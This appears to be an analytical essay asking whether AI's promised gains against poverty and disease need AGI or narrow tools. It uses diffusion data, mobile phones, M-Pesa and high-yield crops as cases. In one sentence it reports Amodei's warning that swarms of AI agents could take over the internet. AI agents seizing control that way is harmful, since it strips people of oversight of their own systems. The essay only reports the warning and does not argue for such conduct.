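# Do the promised benefits of AI for poverty and disease require general systems, or can narrow tools deliver them?

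## The claim that ending poverty and disease needs general AI

Leaders of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to end most disease and, in the more ambitious predictions, to close much of the gap between poor and rich countries. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made this case at length. In a November 2026 video for investors, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). A week earlier, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had predicted significant progress in treating disease within 12 to 18 months.

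These promises affect how fast anyone should build advanced AI. The companies are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a human expert can do, without supervision. Many researchers and the heads of leading AI companies have warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If only AGI can bring the cures and the growth, moving cautiously would mean more deaths, many of them among poor people. The promise is a weak reason to hurry if narrower tools can bring most of the same benefit. The obstacle may also be one that better AI would do little to fix, such as a clinic without a nurse or a treatment that nobody will pay for.

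### Narrow tools, general models and AGI

A narrow tool is an AI system built for one kind of task, such as reading chest X-rays or forecasting rain. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. A general model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, handles many kinds of task. Developers train language models on a huge body of text. Predicting text well takes many abilities, so the models pick up skills that nobody set out to teach.

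In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes narrow from general AI by how predictable its range of abilities is. A chess program may find moves that no human foresaw, but it will only ever play chess, whereas a general model can do things that even its makers did not expect. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, takes AGI to stand for autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). Many systems have one or two of these, but full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. Aguirre thinks both its value and its danger come from this combination.

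Familiar systems fall into this scheme roughly as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Beyond human, at one task |
| Driverless car | High, on the road | Low | Human level or better, at driving |
| Chatbot | Low, and rising | High | Expert level in some fields |
| Chatbot confined to checking a clinician's notes | Low | High in the model, low in the job | Same as the chatbot |
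| AGI | High | High | Expert level or above at nearly everything |

Chatbots have been moving towards the bottom row because their makers now build them into agents that carry out long tasks alone, but they have not reached it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer and much less progress on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt original AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

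Some definitions of AGI leave out autonomy. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus endorses a definition that he and some 30 other researchers signed, which describes AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." A very good chatbot that only answers questions might meet that standard. The stricter definition, which includes autonomy, is more useful here because people who want to stop short of AGI object to systems that combine broad competence with independent action, and much less to broad competence alone.

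The confined chatbot is a general model used as a tool. It has the breadth of a system that AI companies built on the way to AGI, but it does one job under a person who can overrule it. Enthusiasts for general AI can cite its successes as support, and so can Aguirre, because his category of "Tool AI" expressly includes general models at human level, provided people keep control of them. If such a system saves lives in a poor country, that would show that generality was worth having, but not that anyone needed AGI. The enthusiasts' one remaining good argument is that the next, more capable model might do the same job better, though that depends on the job.

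### Amodei's case for powerful AI

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote employee does, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment and people. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This more than meets Aguirre's definition of AGI, and Aguirre cites the phrase in a note to his description of superintelligence, the level beyond AGI. Amodei's forecasts all start from the date such a system exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026.

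The forecasts depend on the system being general. Amodei envisions AI as a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, gets people or robots to run them, and invents new methods of measurement, rather than as a way of analyzing biologists' data. He guesses that such a system could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. But one of his proofs of principle is AlphaFold, which he grants is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

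Amodei argues that powerful AI would speed up progress against poverty and disease, not that people could never end them without it. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks human science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. So "needs" is too strong in the popular version of the argument, and the disagreement is over how many years a general system would save and for whom.

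Amodei is more careful about limits than his critics sometimes allow. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Planes here are a complement, something that another input needs in order to be useful; a medical device has complements too, such as electricity, staff, money and trust. A bottleneck is the scarce input that limits the result, so that more of the others adds little. Amodei asks what the bottlenecks will be once intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five:

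- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and patients respond at rates that planning cannot change, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have more theories than measurements to choose among them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, through law, habit, the behavior of governments and the rules for clinical trials.
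- Physical laws do not bend.

He expects the other factors to greatly limit what intelligence can achieve at first. Over time, he expects intelligence to overcome much of this, for instance through new laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals.

Amodei's first estimate for the poorest countries is that perhaps half of the health benefits AI produces could reach them within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He points out that vaccination campaigns eliminated smallpox and that polio and Guinea worm are nearly gone, and he thinks AI could improve epidemic modeling and the logistics of such campaigns. Some inventions are also easier to deliver, as a single-dose malaria vaccine would be. He shows no calculation for the estimate, and it is a bold guess because he expects the inventions themselves in the same 5 to 10 years. A large share of them would have to reach the poorest countries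 almost as soon as they existed.

The second number is 20% annual economic growth in the developing world, which Amodei calls a "dream scenario". Ten percentage points would come from better economic decisions made with AI advice, and ten from the spread of AI-accelerated technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years, but it would take about ten. Starting from the $2,000 per head he gives for the region, 20% growth yields about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level when he wrote. This calculation overstates the gain because it treats growth of the economy as growth per person, while the region's population is rising. At 10% a year, the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century, the region's income per head would be about $5,200 after ten years.

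Amodei uses East Asia as his precedent for the first ten points. Human planners there used a few policies, such as promoting exports, and he finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could do as well or better. But the record of those policies has been public for decades, and most poor countries have not grown at anything like that rate, which suggests that they lacked more than advice. Economists still disagree about which of the policies mattered, so better analysis might help. Amodei acknowledges the difficulty and asks how governments would come to accept such advisers without losing the right to decide for themselves.

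He says he is less sure of this part. He writes that intelligence has obvious returns in inventing technology, while an economy is full of human constraints and complexity. He names weak institutions, distrust of treatments that work, and corruption, which both causes poverty and is made worse by it. He also worries that automation could make it harder for countries that have not yet industrialized to do so. By the end he is "optimistic" about getting medical advances to poor countries quickly and "hopeful, though not confident" about growth, a difference that readers leave out when they quote the essay as a promise to end poverty.

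### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's later writing keeps the medical forecast but discusses poverty less. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the earlier essay as a "dream" of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks, and focuses on the risks themselves. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called biomedicine the likely source of AI's biggest humanitarian benefits. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and Amodei warned that without reform, AI would jam it. He mentioned developing countries briefly, as places that might benefit if a coalition of democracies coordinated its medical approvals.

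By August, Amodei was conceding that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not delivered (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). A month later he called for an immediate slowdown in AI development because, he said, swarms of AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). In a personal essay that September, he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史*). The best-known proponent of the promise evidently does not think it settles how fast AI should be developed.

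The November 2026 prediction to investors drew ridicule, but Amodei had given a similar date before. In October 2024 he thought that, on an aggressive timeline, his list of cures could be complete in 7 to 12 years, so between 2031 and 2036. The newer prediction of "less than a decade" also ends in 2036. Medical experts cited by TechSpot accept that AI could matter a good deal for cancer and Alzheimer's, but they reject the date because trials take too long. Amodei's own estimate of seven to eight years for the regulatory pipeline supports them. A drug approved by late 2036 would have to enter the pipeline by 2028 or 2029, so meeting the date requires either almost immediate discoveries or much shorter trials.

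### Two kinds of reply

Aguirre accepts that the benefits are real but denies that AGI is the way to get them. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the website for his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he argues that tools can deliver almost everything people want. He says physics and medicine already have researchers, who need better instruments. Developers can also combine narrow systems, general models and ordinary software into larger systems whose workings people can follow. Aguirre wants humans to make the important decisions. Where a system acts alone, he wants a guarantee that states its probability of failure and gives a reason to believe that figure, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. His 2026 essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, which the Future of Life Institute discusses in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, adds legal liability,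 limits on access and international cooperation.

He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI. He calls this "a real cost" but would accept it because people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely. Some other advocates of specialized AI similarly concede that a collection of narrow systems would never equal a general one that improves itself, but they say such a collection could still make the world far better.

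How much longer the cures would take depends on Aguirre's passing claim that developers could probably devise a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, and train a narrow system to beat people at it. Predicting a protein's shape is such a task, but deciding which experiment is worth a year's work is not, or not yet, and neither is persuading a health ministry to change its drug policy. The value of Amodei's virtual biologist lies in doing ill-defined tasks like these. A defender of narrow tools has to argue either that human experts will keep doing them well enough or that a general model can help under supervision.

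Marcus reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He wants the industry to concentrate on specialized tools "engineered for particular problems" and is encouraged by the work of Google DeepMind and of Waymo, which runs driverless cars. His main objection to language models was that they made things up, and he cited a study in which 95% of companies that had tried pilot projects saw little or no return. That objection has lost force as the models have improved. By June 2026, according to Amodei, they were writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The case for preferring specialized tools now has to rest on concerns about control, as Aguirre's does.

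A second group of critics doubts that the choice between general and narrow AI is what matters most. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They distinguish invention, the development of new methods such as language models, from innovation, the making of products with those methods, and from adoption and diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to wide use across people and countries. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and the benefits come only once diffusion is well under way. On this view, a breakthrough in methods does little for a poor country if the later stages are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, but unlike Aguirre, they see no need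 for drastic policy to keep it under control.

Narayanan and Kapoor sharpened their position in November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they hold that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They chart how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They place many AI chief executives in the corner that is high on potential and low on bottlenecks, linking to Amodei's 2024 essay as an example. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who lists five limits on intelligence and says that it "isn't magic fairy dust". The two sides do disagree about what happens to those limits, since Amodei expects intelligence to get around most of them within a decade or so, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the human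 ones to yield only as fast as institutions change.

The two sides have come closer on medicine than the chart suggests. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people who correctly identify clinical trials as the bottleneck tend not to ask how trials could be made faster, perhaps by testing drugs partly in computer simulation. Five months earlier, Amodei had asked regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dosage, and for replacing some of the untreated patients in trials with data. Both now want the agencies reformed. But these are American and European agencies, and speeding them up brings a drug to market in rich countries first. It doesn't necessarily shorten the time the drug then takes to reach a patient in Malawi.

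### The test for each case

General argument will not settle this dispute, because each side can name bottlenecks that support its view. It is more useful to look at specific technologies that poor people needed, where we can see what arrived, when, and what delayed it. For each one, we can ask whether the invention or its delivery was missing, and which kind of system could have supplied what was missing: a narrow tool, a general model used as a tool, or AGI.

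Where the invention was missing, the answer to the second question depends on the work researchers had to do to get a result. A narrow tool suits a search through millions of molecules. Amodei's virtual biologist would be better suited to years of choosing among uncertain lines of research, unless most of that time was spent waiting for plants to grow or patients to fall ill, in which case no system could have saved much. Where delivery was missing, each complement has to be considered separately. Software can plan a supply route or draft a funding application, and a very capable adviser might find a cheaper way to run a clinic. Neither can force a patent holder to lower a price or a government to spend money.

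Invention and delivery can't always be separated, because some inventions make delivery easier. For example, a vaccine that works in one dose instead of several saves nurses' time.

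## How past technologies spread: 25 inventions and the mobile phone

Most of the technologies that changed life in rich countries have also reached poor ones, but they arrived later and were used less. Faster science might shorten the delay, but it would not obviously help with a technology that has arrived and serves only the capital city. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured the two problems separately for 25 major technologies in 139 countries. Their list runs from the mule spindle of 1779, which spun cotton, to the internet, which they date to 1983. Some of their data measure output, such as tons of steel from electric arc furnaces, and some measure equipment, such as the number of computers.

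### Adoption lag and intensity of use

A diffusion curve shows how the amount of a technology in a country, divided by the country's gross domestic product (GDP), changes over time on a logarithmic scale. The curve climbs steeply at first, then more gently. For any one technology, it has nearly the same shape in every country, but its position differs.

The further right a country's curve lies, the later the technology arrived there. This horizontal shift gives the adoption lag, the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country. A country whose lag is 20 years longer than another's takes 20 years longer to reach any given level. The vertical shift gives the intensity of use, with a lower curve meaning that the country uses less of the technology for the size of its economy, however long it has had it.

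Comin and Mestieri estimate both from one equation, which in simplified form is:

log(technology ÷ GDP) = intensity + trend × t + c × log(t − invention year − lag) + corrections

Here t is the year, and the trend and the number c are the same in every country for a given technology. The third term, the logarithm of the years since the technology arrived, represents in the model the growing range of versions in use, as when better steamships join the first ones. It rises fast at first and then hardly at all, so the curve of a country that adopted recently is still flattening quickly. The lag can be estimated from this flattening even where nobody recorded the date of arrival. After some decades the third term barely differs between countries, and any vertical gap that remains between their curves is a difference in intensity. The corrections remove the effects of income per head and of changes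 that affected all technologies alike in the rich group or the poor group.

Suppose that a machine reaches countries A and B ten years after its invention and country C after thirty. A and C use it equally intensively, and B uses it half as much. With invented figures, the number of machines per $100 million of GDP might develop like this:

| Years since invention | A (lag 10, full intensity) | B (lag 10, half intensity) | C (lag 30, full intensity) |
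|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| 80 | 110 | 55 | 100 |

In year 40, B and C look the same. By year 80, C has nearly caught up with A, while B is still at half. Bringing the machine to B a few years sooner would not change that gap.

The gap per person is even larger, because intensity is measured relative to GDP. If income per head is $40,000 in A and $4,000 in B, then in year 80 A has 44 machines per 1,000 people and B has about two. Income accounts for a factor of ten in that difference and intensity for a factor of two.

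### Arrival caught up, but use did not

Across all the technologies and countries, the average adoption lag was 42 years. Comin and Mestieri put the average intensity of use outside the West at 47% of the Western level, where "the West" means 17 rich countries, including Japan. That figure seems too high, because their table's average includes the Western countries, which stand at 100% by definition. Leaving them out lowers it to about 36%. The example above used a count of machines, but in the model a 1% rise in intensity raises the quantity of a technology by around 4%, so a country at 47% has much less than 47% as much equipment, other things being equal.

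The averages hide large differences between technologies.

| Technology | Invention | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Railways (passengers) | 1825 | 73 | 63% |
| Telephone (landline) | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30% |
| Fertilizer | 1910 | 43 | 38% |
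| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shrank everywhere, and it shrank faster in poor countries. On the fitted trend, an invention from 1820 took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. An invention from 1983 took about 11 and 14 years, so the gap between the two groups fell from more than four decades to three or four years.

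Intensity moved the other way, with the fitted trend for non-Western countries falling from about 55% of the Western level for an invention of 1820 to about 24% for one of 1983. This trend is much rougher than the first, explaining only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West. As the table shows, computers, mobile phones and the internet came closer to Western levels of use than cars and tractors, which are a century older. Comin and Mestieri mention that there may instead have been a single drop around 1860, though a steady decline fits their data somewhat better. It is safer to say that the gap in use has been wide for most inventions since the late nineteenth century than that it widens with each new one.

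### How much of the income gap this accounts for

Average income in the West was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri built a simulation to find out how much of this divergence comes from technology. In the simulation, the world's best technology improves slowly until 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine, and ten times as fast from then on. After 1765, groups of countries differ only in how long the improvements take to reach them and how intensively they use them, with both estimated for each group.

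In the simulation, the income gap grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. In the historical data it grew by a factor of 3.9, so the two differences in diffusion account for about 75% of the increase. If the simulation allows demand for technology to rise faster than income, the gap grows by a factor of 2.62 and the share falls to 67%.

Comin and Mestieri then simulated holding each cause in turn at its pre-industrial level. If intensity had stayed at that level, poor countries would have been about as far behind the West in 2000 as they were in 1820. If lags had stayed at that level instead, the gap would have grown by a factor of 3.5. So earlier arrival did help poor countries, but low use outweighed that help. Late arrival accounts for half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. Amodei's forecast for poor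 countries relies heavily on new technology arriving fast, but arrival was already getting faster without AI.

The word "account" does not imply cause here, because the simulation takes the lags and intensities as given. It can't show whether low use of tractors makes a country poor or results from its poverty. The statistical corrections for income reduce this problem but don't remove it. Comin and Mestieri also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, mostly where the data missed the bend in the curve. Their medical technologies are kidney transplants, liver transplants and heart surgery, and a drug or vaccine that a nurse can give in a village may spread quite differently.

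The largest gap in the theory is that it does not explain why intensity diverged. Comin and Mestieri looked for a pattern among the technologies and found nothing promising. Later technologies do not need more capital than early ones, for example. The usual explanations based on countries' own traits also fail, because geography has not changed and the quality of institutions has, if anything, become more similar across countries. The model represents whatever discourages a technology's use as a sort of hidden tax on it. The obstacle could be missing roads for cars, scarce credit, or a powerful group that blocks a competitor, and Comin and Mestieri take no position on which matters most.

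Both sides of the argument about AI can cite this gap. If poor countries have used technology less because they lacked engineers, managers and doctors, then a machine that supplies expertise cheaply could do what no earlier invention did, but it would help much less if the cause was unreliable electricity or bad government. Averages over 139 countries can't show which explanation is right.

### Why the mobile phone spread so fast in Africa

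The mobile phone in sub-Saharan Africa is the favourite counterexample to this pessimism, cited by Amodei among others, and it is a good one. In *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (2010), Jenny Aker and Isaac Mbiti reported that the region already had ten times as many mobile phones as landlines, and that subscriptions had grown by 49% a year between 2002 and 2007. Comin and Mestieri's technology data end in the early 2000s and miss most of this boom, but the mobile phone still does better than the landline in their table on both lag and intensity.

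State monopolies had provided most landlines. Customers could wait years for a connection, and every line needed a wire to the house. In the 1990s, African governments began to license private mobile operators, which competed for customers and made money on each one. A single mast served thousands of people. Where there was no electricity grid, operators ran masts on diesel generators, and people paid a small fee to charge their phones at a shop.

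Prepaid credit let mobile operators serve people who lacked the address, bank account or steady income that monthly billing requires. Customers bought a few minutes of airtime from a kiosk when they had the cash, and the operator ran no risk of an unpaid bill. Families and neighbours also shared handsets, so many more people used phones than owned them.

The mobile phone needed fewer complements than the landline. Better engineering got around a weak state, which is what Amodei hopes AI will do on a larger scale. But unlike many useful things, the phone worked without a nurse, a teacher or a ministry, and the people who benefited from it were willing and able to pay for it. The state still had one essential job, letting private operators in.

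### M-Pesa and poverty in Kenya

Phones also made a new kind of bank possible. In 2007 Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone. A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits it to the customer's phone account. The customer then sends the money by text message, which works on even the cheapest handset, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. A worker in Nairobi could now send money to family without trusting a bus driver to carry the cash.

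The best-known estimate of M-Pesa's effect comes from Tavneet Suri and William Jack, in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016). There was no randomized trial of M-Pesa, so Suri and Jack used the uneven growth of its agent network. They surveyed households several times between 2008 and 2014, and compared those that had gained many agents near their homes in the early years with those that had gained few. Nearly all Kenyan households used M-Pesa by 2014, so the study compares households with better and worse early access rather than users and non-users.

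Households with better access to M-Pesa consumed more per person and were less likely to be poor, and the effect was stronger in households headed by women. Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty and had led 185,000 women to move from farming to business or retail as their main work. Two probable reasons were that M-Pesa made it easier to save and to get help in bad times. In an earlier study, Suri and Jack had found that an illness or a failed harvest cut consumption by about 7% among non-users, while users' consumption held steady because relatives could send them money quickly.

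A weakness of the design is that agents are shopkeepers, who may have opened where they expected business to grow anyway. Suri and Jack checked agents' locations against what they knew about the households, but they could not check what the shopkeepers knew. Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere argued in 2019 that the study ignored the small businesses that fail when newcomers crowd into the same trades, the debts that Kenyans run up through their phones, and the profits that leave the country. The point about failing businesses most weakens the national figure. If a woman opens a stall and takes half her customers from the stall next door, a survey may record her gain but miss her neighbour's loss.

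A randomized trial in rural Mozambique, by Cátia Batista and Pedro Vicente, avoids the problem of where agents choose to open, because the trial assigned mobile money to places at random. People in the places that got it again coped better with shocks. They also invested less in farming, and more of them moved away. The evidence that mobile money helps poor families through bad times is therefore fairly strong, but the figure of 194,000 households is much less certain. Even if it is right, it accounts for only a modest part of the fall in Kenya's official poverty rate, from about 47% to 36% in the decade to 2015–16.

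M-Pesa used no AI, and it is hard to see what a more capable system would have added. It depended on the Kenyan central bank's decision to let a phone company move money without a banking licence. Nigeria had the same technology available, but its regulators kept phone companies out of the business for years, and mobile money grew far more slowly there.

### Under coverage but offline

Calls and text messages need only a basic phone, but most AI services need the internet. In poor countries, getting online usually requires a smartphone, and smartphones have spread less widely than mobile phones as a whole.

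Mobile networks have reached nearly everyone. In September 2026, GSMA, the association of mobile operators, reported that 4.8 billion people use mobile internet on their own device. Another 3.1 billion live within range of a network but do not, which GSMA calls the usage gap. Mobile internet gained about 160 million users in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024.

Africa has the widest gap between mobile internet coverage and use. At the end of 2025, networks covered 92% of the continent's people and 28% used mobile internet on their own device, according to EconoTimes' *Africa’s Mobile Internet Use Trails Coverage by 64%, GSMA Says* (2026). TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that between 2015 and 2024, the share of Africans without coverage fell from 41% to 9%, while the share who had coverage but did not use it grew by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%. These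 figures imply that the share of users roughly doubled, from about 14%. But most of the people newly reached by networks did not start using them, which resembles Comin and Mestieri's pattern of early arrival and low use.

GSMA's count makes the problem look somewhat larger than it is because it leaves out people who borrow a phone. In 2024, another 710 million people worldwide went online through shared or secondary devices, according to TelecomLead's *Mobile Internet Adoption Surges in 2024, But 3.1 bn People Remain Offline*. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that counts use by any means, estimates that about two billion people are offline in 2026 (Pham, 2026, *Two billion people remain offline despite global internet growth, says ITU*).

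Handset prices are the largest obstacle in GSMA's surveys of low- and middle-income countries, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. GSMA has an interest in stressing price because its members would profit from cheaper phones, but a price that high would deter most buyers.

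AI could plausibly reduce the second obstacle. Someone who cannot read could talk to an assistant in Hausa and have it fill in a form, but they would still need a phone.

### Does AI arrive early and get little use?

AI reached most countries with almost no lag, since people there could open ChatGPT in a browser soon after OpenAI released it at the end of 2022. Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-adopted technology in history, with 1.2 billion users in under three years. But Microsoft also found adoption below 10% in some of the poorest countries of Africa and Asia, and estimated that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or device they need to use AI.

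Since then, Microsoft has regularly estimated the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period. Microsoft (2026) published the figures for 2025 in January, and Microsoft (2026) added the first quarter of 2026 in May. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports the latest figures, from the September edition.

| Period | Global North | Global South | South as a share of North |
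|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 56% |

Microsoft stresses that the gap in AI use between North and South is widening. It has grown from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. People in the South have remained a little more than half as likely to use AI as people in the North, and in the latest quarter AI use grew slightly faster there in relative terms. The gap in mobile internet is wider. GSMA's *Breaking barriers handset affordability* (2025) reports that 25% of people in sub-Saharan Africa subscribe, against 77% in Europe and Central Asia. However, those figures compare the poorest region with a rich one, whereas the South in Microsoft's figures includes many middle-income countries.

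These estimates need some caution because Microsoft derives them from activity on its own platforms, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and internet access. The adjustment matters most where people mainly use phones, which includes most poor countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Above all, Microsoft counts people, so someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

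Anthropic measures the amount of use instead, though only for its own product, Claude. Its Economic Index of September 2025 divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Israel scored 7 and Singapore about 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. By this measure, the average working-age Israeli used Claude 35 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. The index probably exaggerates the gap in AI use between countries, since Claude is popular with programmers and people in poor countries may prefer free rivals. Still, it suggests that countries differ far more in how much people use AI than in how many have tried it.

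AI has arrived early in poor countries, but so far they use it much less than rich countries do. Nobody can yet say whether this gap will last. In the invented example, the late country and the low-use country had identical figures in year 40, and only their later figures differed. Chatbots have existed for four years, which is too short a record for Comin and Mestieri to have estimated an adoption lag, and poor countries may simply be at an earlier point on the same curve.

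The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* attributes low AI use in developing regions to weak electricity, poor connections, missing skills and weak institutions. It advises governments there to adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs rather than build frontier models. That is sensible advice about what poor countries should pay for, but it doesn't settle whether frontier models built elsewhere will be useful there.

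More capable models have already made language less of an obstacle to using AI. In its 2025 report, Microsoft found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, used AI less than their income and internet access would predict. In the first quarter of 2026, use accelerated in Asia, most of all in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, partly because the models had improved in Asian languages. Enthusiasts for general AI have this kind of capability gain in mind, but so far the clearest examples come from countries where most people already had phones and electricity.

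The building of advanced AI is currently making it harder for people without a phone to get one, because data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips. GSMA reports that memory cost over twice as much in early 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, and that the price rose another 80 to 90% in the spring. It had calculated that almost 1.6 billion people living within network coverage could afford a $30 smartphone, and about 2.2 billion a $20 one, but it now considers neither price achievable.

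## High-yield crops: a case where new invention was needed

The high-yielding wheat and rice that Asian farmers began to plant in the mid-1960s were bred for poor countries from the start, unlike telephones and computers, which were designed for customers in rich countries and reached poor ones later. The spread of these crops, known as the Green Revolution, is the strongest historical evidence that research can cut poverty on a large scale. Amodei hopes AI will help bring about a second Green Revolution.

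### How short stems raise yields

Fertilizer makes a traditional wheat or rice plant grow taller as well as produce more grain. With a heavy head on a long, weak stem, the plant tends to topple over, and the farmer loses much of the extra harvest. Semi-dwarf varieties carry a gene that keeps the stem short and stiff. According to *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021), these plants put less energy into stalks and leaves and more into grain, and they stay upright under heavy doses of fertilizer. High-yielding varieties typically produce at least 50% more than traditional ones with the same inputs, and fertilizer often widens the gap.

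The genes for short stems were old, since Japanese farmers had long grown short wheat. The American breeder Orville Vogel began crossing it with American varieties in 1949. In 1953 short-stemmed lines reached Mexico, where Norman Borlaug led a breeding programme that the Rockefeller Foundation had started in 1943. Borlaug's team crossed them with its own wheats, which resisted a fungus called rust. To save time, the team grew two generations a year, one in the north of Mexico in winter and one in the central highlands in summer.

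Breeders improved rice in the same way. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. Its breeders crossed a short Taiwanese variety with a tall Indonesian one in 1962 and released the result, IR8, in 1966. National aid agencies soon joined the foundations as donors. They wanted to prevent famine, and the American government also feared that hungry peasants in Asia would turn to communism. In 1971 the donors formed CGIAR, a network of research centres that still breeds many of the crops poor countries grow.

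Nobody owned the new varieties, and farmers could save wheat or rice seed from one harvest to plant for the next, or sell it to a neighbour. India's government helped by importing seed, subsidizing fertilizer and guaranteeing farmers a price for their grain. According to FAO, the United Nations' food agency, modern varieties covered 19% of Asia's wheat land in 1970 and 86% in 1998.

### Measuring the effect

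The seeds' contribution to economic growth is hard to measure, because a well-run country might have adopted them sooner and grown faster anyway. Gollin and colleagues address this problem by using the date on which an international centre first released a high-yielding variety of each crop. Scientists in rich countries had already worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so those crops came first, in 1965 and 1966. Millet followed in 1982, sorghum in 1983, cassava in 1984 and yam in 1990. How early a country could benefit therefore depended mainly on what its farmers already grew.

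Gollin and colleagues first estimated how the release of new varieties affected a crop's yields. Using data from 90 developing countries between 1945 and 2010, they compared 16 crops that received new varieties with one another and with nine minor crops, such as quinoa, that did not. They compared crops within the same country and year, so a drought or a change of government that affected all crops alike could not distort the result. Before a release, a crop's yields moved in line with those of other crops. Ten years after the release, they were 9% higher than they would otherwise have been, and after forty years they were 75% higher.

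The next step was to predict how much each country gained:

predicted yield = sum over all crops of (share of food output in 1961–64 × growth factor since release)

A result of 1 means no gain. On average, a release added about 1.3% a year to the yields of cereals and 0.9% to those of root crops. By 2010, a cereal released in 1966 therefore has a growth factor of about 1.77, and a root crop released in 1984 about 1.26. For a country whose output was 80% rice and 20% cassava, the result is 0.8 × 1.77 + 0.2 × 1.26 = 1.67, a gain of 67%. With the shares reversed, the gain is 36%. Gollin and colleagues then tested whether countries with larger predicted gains grew richer, giving the gain more weight where more people worked in farming.

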